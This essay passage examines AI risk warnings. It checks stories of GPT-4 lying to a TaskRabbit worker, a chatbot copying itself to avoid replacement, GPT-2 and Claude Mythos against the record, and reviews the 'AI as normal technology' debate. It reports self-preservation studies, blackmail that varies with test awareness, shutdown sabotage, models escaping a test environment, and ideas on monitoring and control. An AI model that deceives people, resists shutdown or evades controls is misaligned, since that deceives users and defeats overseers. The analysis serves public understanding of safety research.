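There is evidence for this in what Amodei writes. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Newport has complained all along that the companies present themselves as stewards of something nobody can stop, and here a chief executive does so in his own words. (Anthropic's June report was more careful, and said that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.)

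If ideology explains the warnings, the accusation of cynicism mostly fails. Critics then have to show that people who believe such warnings must stop building AI, and to do that they have to answer, on its merits, the argument that it is better for a careful developer to build it. It is also harder to argue that the companies should stop warning. Advertising that frightens people for profit deserves contempt, but a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous and kept quiet would be doing what the oil companies did when they concealed what they knew about climate change.

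The history of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. In *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*, a reply to the September essay, Zappable objects that Newport implies we can ignore the people giving the warnings because they are weird. Newport does point out that leaders with few ties to rationalism, such as Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia, are much calmer. But Huang sells chips to AI companies and has his own reasons to discourage panic. The rationalist movement may also have attracted people who already feared AI, in addition to alarming others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose knowledge of neural networks doesn't come from Yudkowsky, considers a 10% risk of extinction not unreasonable, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus knows of no realistic way extinction could happen.

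Ng advises arguing about the substance, because any particular person's motives are hard to guess. Outsiders struggle to do that because they can't see all the models that company employees can. Axios argues that dismissing those employees would be reckless, but in the same article calls their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Newport's proposal for compulsory assessments before release would help, whatever the companies believe, because independent examiners could look at the same models.

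Even if the companies believe their warnings, it is unclear whether the warnings help them sell anything. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which included the July letter and Coxon's resignation. Mowshowitz considers this slow by the company's standards and blames unpopular models and stronger rivals. Too much else was changing for anyone to isolate the effect of the warnings from that figure. A researcher could test for an effect by giving business customers and investors the same description of a new model, adding a warning of catastrophe for a randomly chosen half, and comparing what each group would pay.

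## Frightening AI stories checked against the record

A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still describe a particular danger inaccurately. Four stories have done much to frighten people: GPT-4 tricking a stranger in 2023, a chatbot copying itself to avoid replacement, OpenAI withholding GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. People who retell them usually leave out something important, but none of the four is made up. Independent tests support the part of the Mythos story that worried Anthropic most.

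### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a captcha. Captchas are visual puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Cox covered the test for Vice, and Yuval Noah Harari later told the story on two American television programmes and in the New York Times. In Harari's version, GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it went online and hired someone. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people.

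ARC Evals, which ran the test and later became the evaluator METR, published much of the log in *The TaskRabbit example*. Its researchers had told the model that it could not read captchas and should hire a person to open an account for it with a captcha-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed, then described the resulting pages to it in text.

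The worker opened the account, but logging in required another captcha. The model proposed giving the captcha to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have read it either. The researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and he replied with the answer. When the website required one more captcha, he asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot.

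Before replying, the model wrote in its notes that it should not reveal that it was an AI and should make up an excuse. Nobody had told it to lie at that point, although giving it a false name strongly suggested that it should hide what it was. The worker believed the excuse and solved the captcha. The model gave him five stars and a 10% tip, but the captcha expired before the model entered his answer, and the researcher ended the test.

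Quanta Magazine used this log to call Harari's version "wildly misleading", which is fair. But on 14 April 2026 it had to correct its own essay, which had misdescribed how people guided the model. In the corrected version, Quanta still attributes the prompting to OpenAI's researchers, though ARC Evals ran the test. It also says people nudged the model when it "forgot what it was doing", but in the log the model had a bad plan.

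The essay argues that a chatbot exists to produce plausible text, and that poor eyesight is a plausible reason for a woman named Mary Brown to need help with a captcha. That may well be where the excuse came from, but the same excuse would be useful to a fraudster, who could supply the false name and the debit card as easily as a researcher did. The log therefore supports Harari's conclusion that a language model could deceive a stranger in 2023, but not his suggestion that GPT-4 thought of hiring someone and carried out the plan by itself.

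ARC Evals says it helped the model past obstacles that seemed trivial because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. It says its purpose is to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Helping the model is a sensible way to look ahead, as long as readers learn about the help. In later tests, the group stopped helping models that got stuck and intervened only when a model refused to do something.

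### The chatbot that copied itself

In a July 2025 lecture in London, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot whose testers had warned it that a newer model on another machine would replace it. He said the chatbot responded by copying itself to that machine, which he took as a sign that it really didn't want to be shut down.

Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The testers told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. The model then came across an invented message in which the company said it had abandoned that goal and was shutting the model down. The message also included information on how the model could copy itself. A model that copies itself under these conditions is at least partly following the testers' instructions.

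But when the magazine asked Hinton about his account, he said he had based it on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The essay does not establish whether that paragraph described the same test, so it may have compared Hinton's account with a different test from the one he was describing.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). The paper distinguishes between a capability, which is something a model can do, and a propensity, which is something it tends to attempt. Apollo Research's test is decent evidence of a capability but poor evidence of a propensity. Testers usually reply that they are examining what a model can do under given conditions, and that a forceful instruction is one of those conditions. Carmakers similarly use crash tests to learn what happens when a car hits a wall,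 not how often drivers hit walls.

That reply fails if people repeat the result without the conditions, and the testers themselves haven't always been careful. Summerfield and colleagues quote a passage in which the testers write that five models have "scheming capabilities" but also that the models "readily engage" in scheming, which sounds like a claim about propensity.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in tests of AI scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions and careless talk about what models want. They still think scheming is possible in principle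 and deserves better tests, because developers often reward behaviour they didn't intend and models learn from text full of human plots.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a better-controlled test, appeared in November 2026. It ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person handed an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or pass its work to a replacement. The researchers counted as self-preservation anything the agent did to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome, whatever reason it gave, and made no claim about its intentions. Agents did this in 26.4% of runs. In 70% of those runs, the outcome the person needed never happened.

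The scenarios deliberately pushed agents towards self-preservation, so 26.4% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary offices. The comparisons are more informative. When agents faced a restriction instead of deletion, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The rate for individual models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't simply grow with each new model. Reading the conversation was often not enough to detect it, because in 43% of the cases the agent appeared to comply but never took the step it had promised or claimed.

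Quanta Magazine's essay is too reassuring when it concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will resist shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage for most models but didn't eliminate it. They also cite one in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. If the model had been playing along with its testers, as the essay suggests, we would probably expect more blackmail in the runs where it stated that it was being tested.

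None of this requires a will to live. Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve its goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this picture of intelligence is wrong, because a person you send for coffee doesn't try to collect all the world's resources first. But she added that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

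### GPT-2's delayed release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage for several convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Many news reports described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been more tentative, calling the decision an experiment, saying it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledging that other researchers could reproduce its results.

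OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and had learned that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Its detection program recognised the model's output about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on alone. Two graduate students at Brown University had meanwhile trained their own model of the same size, so withholding the original could not have held back the technology for long.

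Critics often call the warnings about GPT-2 a false alarm, and they are right about that model. Anyone has been able to download the full version since November 2019, and nobody has traced a major wave of fraud or propaganda to it. The lack of misuse before then is weaker evidence, because only the smaller versions were public. Releasing the model in stages also had a practical justification, since a company can't recall a model once people have copied it.

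When it warned about GPT-2, OpenAI was roughly right that people would misuse language models, but wrong about which model would first be good enough to matter. In 2022 it wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, the next model in the series. Political disinformation had been a leading worry, but the real cases also included spam for dubious medical products.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos

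Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

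Anthropic warned that such abilities could severely harm economies, public safety and national security if they spread to careless or hostile people. It therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their code first.

Some readers took the warning at face value. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. Others saw it as advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had uncritically repeated a false claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A BBC critique that spring questioned why AI companies advertise the dangers of their own products. Rob Wiblin, a podcast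 host whom critics had accused of alarmism over the model, was undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

### Why false alarms matter

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected more specifically that Anthropic had given no false positive rate, the share of sound code that a tool wrongly flags as flawed. Without that rate, a count of thousands of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret.

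Suppose a program contains 10,000 functions, or self-contained blocks of code, and 50 of them are flawed. A tool that catches 90% of the flawed functions raises 45 real alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, it raises about 498 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If each alarm takes an hour to check, the programmers will spend about 543 hours to find 45 flaws and still miss five.

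The table shows the same tool with lower false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 5 | 90% |

A tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound functions would be close to useless here, because sound functions outnumber flawed ones by about 200 to one. For nine in ten of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one sound function in 2,000.

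Anthropic reported on 22 May, in its update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

This answers much of Khlaaf's objection, because it means the alarms were usually worth checking. But she asked for the false positive rate, which nobody can calculate from this figure without knowing how much sound code the model examined. The figure also doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

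By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. More than 80% remained unreviewed, and because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, the reviewed ones may not represent the rest. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and bugs that the software's maintainers won't fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

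Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records about five months into Glasswing. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also doubted that so many findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than it had marked as fixed. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry if someone already knew about the flaw or if editing the details created a new entry.

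### Five findings in curl, then 45 more

The most detailed outside account comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned its code and sent the results to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that his team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour in question. (Epoch AI, a research group, counts all four as false positives.)

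Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he noted that the earlier tools had removed the easier bugs and that the model might do better on other software. Mythos had also missed some flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan found 18 flaws, all of medium or low severity, including one that had been in the code for 25 years.

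In November Anthropic's newer scanning service sent curl another 45 vulnerability reports. It isn't clear which model the service uses. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that Anthropic's suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a real vulnerability. The 91% figure is close to the share that Anthropic's reviewers confirm. Reviewers and maintainers can evidently agree about the code and still arrive at very different success rates, because they differ on which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its threshold.

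Despite these results, the scanner is hard to dismiss because it also found what Stenberg calls one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Stenberg and Schneier were writing mainly about how well Mythos finds flaws, but Anthropic's researchers were more worried about its ability to develop exploits for them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The model could turn individual flaws into the parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack.

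Outside tests support this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which researchers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

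Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the broadest review, combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, reaching in April a level that the trend predicted for about November. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

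Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this partly to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, so those tests couldn't distinguish them.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, published serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the $100 million of free use gave people a reason to look harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier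 version with Claude Opus 4.6. This result is open to the same doubt, because Anthropic does not say how much effort was spent with each model, and a fair comparison would give both the same code and budget.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview probably did improve on older models in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. If so, the kind of evidence Khlaaf asked for in April would have helped Anthropic's case. Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities "aren't just hype", and that software makers would have to repair flaws much faster if such models became widely available. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model's ability to find flaws was exaggerated, but mostly wrong to say the same of its ability to exploit them.

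### The June release and the unrepaired flaws

Anthropic's handling of the release is harder to defend. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm from misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It also released a public version, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

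Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so the release fit its plan. But its public statements implied that its safeguards had gone from inadequate to adequate in under three weeks. This makes the Trump administration's export controls on the new models easier to understand, since officials who had believed the April warning had some reason to be alarmed by a public release in June.

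The delay was supposed to give defenders time to repair their software, but open-source projects had repaired little of theirs. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of patches for 629. The maintainers' workload explains much of the gap between reports and patches, though Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the May figures. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

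A lower false positive rate doesn't solve this problem. Stenberg writes that the invented AI reports that wasted his team's time have almost disappeared since the spring, but a flood of accurate ones has replaced them. The project's main maintainers are overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report its less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers can help, even though this gives attackers a little longer to exploit the flaws.

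## The theory that AI is a normal technology

Anthropic's models can find flaws in open-source software much faster than a few overworked maintainers can repair them. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar delays throughout the economy. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions change slowly however fast the models improve.

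Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a normal technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They describe today's AI as a tool, not as anything like a new species, and predict that people can stay in control of AI for the foreseeable future without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also argue that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies.

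In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their theory is as much a prescription as a prediction. The prediction depends on the prescription, because AI is more likely to stay under control if people work to control it. This makes the theory harder to refute, because if AI caused a disaster in a country that had ignored their advice, they could fairly say they had never promised safety without effort.

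### Why a new model takes years to change much

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish three processes that people often treat as one when they talk about progress in AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, that make AI capable of more. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the adoption of those products across society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. An invention can be sudden, but it has little effect on the economy until it has been turned into products and people have adopted them.

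In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The table shows how he would measure each stage and what he thinks slows it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
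| Innovation | AI code editors | Trials with working professionals | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

Invention slows when researchers all follow the same fashion. For decades, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. The number of AI papers now doubles in under two years, but a study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more. The theory depends least on this limit, because Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's effects would be gradual even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

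Innovation is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let cars crash repeatedly to learn. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn on the job in each industry, or even in each firm. Benchmarks don't reveal this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

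The main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

### What went wrong with the Epic sepsis tool

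Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors often struggle to spot early. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's hospital-records software, estimates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. Epic had reported a score of 76% to 83% on a standard measure of accuracy. The score is the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. In an independent test, the tool scored 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

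Epic's sepsis prediction tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 12% of the alerts were correct. Doctors would therefore have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The tool still missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and it rarely caught one that doctors had overlooked. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

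Kapoor and Narayanan explain that Epic's sepsis prediction tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That clue can help a program do well in a test on old records, because a patient whom doctors are treating for sepsis probably has it, but it comes too late to help at the bedside. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so the tool was learning to predict what doctors had already noticed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the tool's predictions from before treatment began. Those predictions could not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

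The tool is a good example of a product that passes its maker's tests and fails in use. Kapoor and Narayanan also use it to explain why AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous, but it is a poor example of that. Safety concerns evidently did not hold it back, since hundreds of American hospitals had already installed it when the Michigan researchers pointed out that nobody had evaluated it adequately.

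Their better evidence is a review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. These uses had still multiplied, so the review shows that institutions are slow to adopt advanced methods, not that they are slow to automate decisions. A largely sympathetic reviewer at O'Reilly, a technology publisher, complains that Kapoor and Narayanan only touch on the risks of scale. A prejudiced employer once had to reject women or minorities one at a time, but software can reject them in bulk.

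### Whether software spreads faster than electricity did

The main rebuttal to the essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six of the essay's theses, starting with the claim that AI diffuses slowly. The AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

A company can offer new software to billions of people on the day it is ready, whereas electricity needed wires and new factories. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that access is not the same as use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive and their owners may have spent far more time on them. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers when measured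 by hours of use.

Radiology supports the theory that AI is a normal technology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any particular skill, which suggests that something other than AI's ability is limiting its use.

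Some work has changed much faster. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code in little more than a year. An AI company is an extreme case, with expert users, no regulator to approve each change and automatic tests that catch many mistakes, so its experience is a poor guide to hospitals or courts. Kapoor and Narayanan expect different sectors to change at different speeds. Still, the industry that builds AI is one of the fastest to change, which is a difficulty for their theory.

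### Whether AI research can escape the limits

If AI automates AI research, human researchers will no longer set the pace of invention. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers this a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Kapoor and Narayanan said so little about it. In April 2025 they allowed that recursive self-improvement might produce an unlimited speed-up, but they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually, since AI developers already relied heavily on AI. That September they wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement.

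Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI capable of improving itself would not overturn their theory, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the software and a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model might suggest a new drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years.

The argument that AI will spread slowly is convincing for medicine, but less so for an AI company, which can invent a model, turn it into a tool and use it in its own offices within weeks. The company still needs chips and electricity, but it doesn't have to wait for customers to retrain their staff or for legislators to act. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That distinction is less clear when a company uses its newest model to build the next one. Trouble can also start before a product reaches a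 customer, as it did when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in 2026.

### From capability to power

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to change one's environment. In their account, people would lose control in two steps. A very capable system would gain a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Kapoor and Narayanan have little faith in alignment and would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

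The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan's explanation that power is a property of both an AI system and its environment, which "is something that we control". For example, a program that can plan a perfect bank transfer can't move any money until someone gives it access to an account.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think comparing the intelligence of people and machines is a mistake. People today differ little in biology from their prehistoric ancestors but have vastly more power, thanks to their knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool, so they think AI on its own should be compared with people who use AI. They admit that in chess a person can add almost nothing to the computer, but they attribute this to the speed of calculation, which they think matters in few real tasks. In forecasting elections, for instance, they believe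 trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets on anyone's accuracy.

Alexander objects that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to give people the best possible forecasting ability. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this misses their point, because they mean people with modern data, training and tools. Their reply clarifies their claim, but it doesn't show that such people are near the limit of forecasting ability.

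They make the same prediction about persuasion. That prediction is important because Swoboda and colleagues argued that a superintelligence could persuade people to supply whatever it lacked. If it could, we would not control its environment for long.

### How people would keep control

Kapoor and Narayanan take most of their methods of control from ordinary engineering and computer security. For example, a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can give it access to the refund system and nothing else. The shop can also stop payments automatically when the daily total passes a limit, hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and have an auditor check a sample of refunds every month. Requiring a person to approve every refund would probably work less well, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

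They expect firms to adopt such measures mainly because badly controlled AI loses money. They also predict that more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Self-driving cars are their best evidence that the market rewards safety. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of poor safety, and Uber sold it.

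Kapoor and Narayanan concede that market pressure has done less to make social media safe than it has for cars. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies have been under less pressure to fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Market pressure will protect people much better in the first case, and regulators may have to provide the missing protection in the second.

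### Whether AI is too opaque to count as normal

The shop's precautions are reliable only if the agent isn't trying to defeat them. Developers train a language model instead of writing its rules line by line, so they can't find its aims by reading its code. *Prospect* contrasts the essay with the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*. He says researchers have caught AI systems telling what look like deliberate lies that nobody instructed or trained them to tell. The AI Futures Project therefore disputes that control is enough without alignment.

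Kapoor and Narayanan argue that organisations try out new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole when sent to get paperclips, its owners would stop using it long before they let it run a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that leading models already show some deception, but call it an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings, which the model can't easily prevent, and can use other AI systems to help detect deception.

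Opacity alone doesn't make AI abnormal, because doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials instead. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is in a trial, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to in the blackmail research described earlier. This doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, but a trial is much less useful if a system can recognise it.

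The writer Derek Thompson finds Kapoor and Narayanan convincing on jobs but not on safety, because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't foresee. A company can't easily restrict access to an ability it doesn't know about. The best answer in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is to give each system access only to what its task requires. That should limit the damage from unforeseen abilities, though customers often buy agents because they can access many things.

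### Whether a small chance of catastrophe is enough

Kapoor and Narayanan describe what they consider the median outcome but do not estimate its probability. Even if they are right about the median, the worst cases could be terrible. By Price's rule, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it.

Taken strictly, this rule is extremely demanding. Suppose we accept Price's aviation figure of one serious accident in ten million flights, and each accident kills 200 people. An event that killed all eight billion of us would be 40 million times worse, so to keep the expected number of deaths the same, its probability would have to be no more than one in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, and Price asks for far less. We can't use the rule to decide which technologies to forbid, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who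 wants to ignore a catastrophe because it is "unlikely".

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. An insurer can use records of past car crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so the published figures are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they acknowledge that concrete evidence might come too late, but point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which could also end humanity.

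Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on decisions that people have not yet made. They call a risk speculative if, like the asteroid's, it might turn out to be zero on closer study. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category and recommend more research.

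The asteroid is an odd example to use in arguing for less worry. The 2% estimate was a good reason to keep measuring, and a higher estimate would have been a reason to prepare. Astronomers also knew the date of the possible impact, but nobody knows when a dangerously misaligned AI could arrive, if it ever does, so the research may not finish in time. The AI Futures Project criticizes this step of classing a risk as speculative and then giving it a low priority.

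Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument about the remedies. Judging a policy requires estimating its effects as well as the danger, and they think restricting AI to a few companies might make catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the restriction would be a mistake even if the risk of extinction were 10%. They also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer measures that would help no matter which side is right, such as transparency, monitoring of how people use AI, and funding for research on risks.

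Price could accept all of those measures, since his rule requires us to keep watching for disaster but doesn't specify a policy. The dispute is over whether restrictions would make things worse.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience means acting now so that society can cope better with whatever goes wrong later. Phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords, show why Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

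The alternative is nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this concentrates power and relies on a single barrier, which makes the shock more sudden when that barrier fails. Nuclear nonproliferation partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can catch up with the best models in months. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the choice is difficult, because releasing AI openly makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could put something uncontrollable into the world if it is not.

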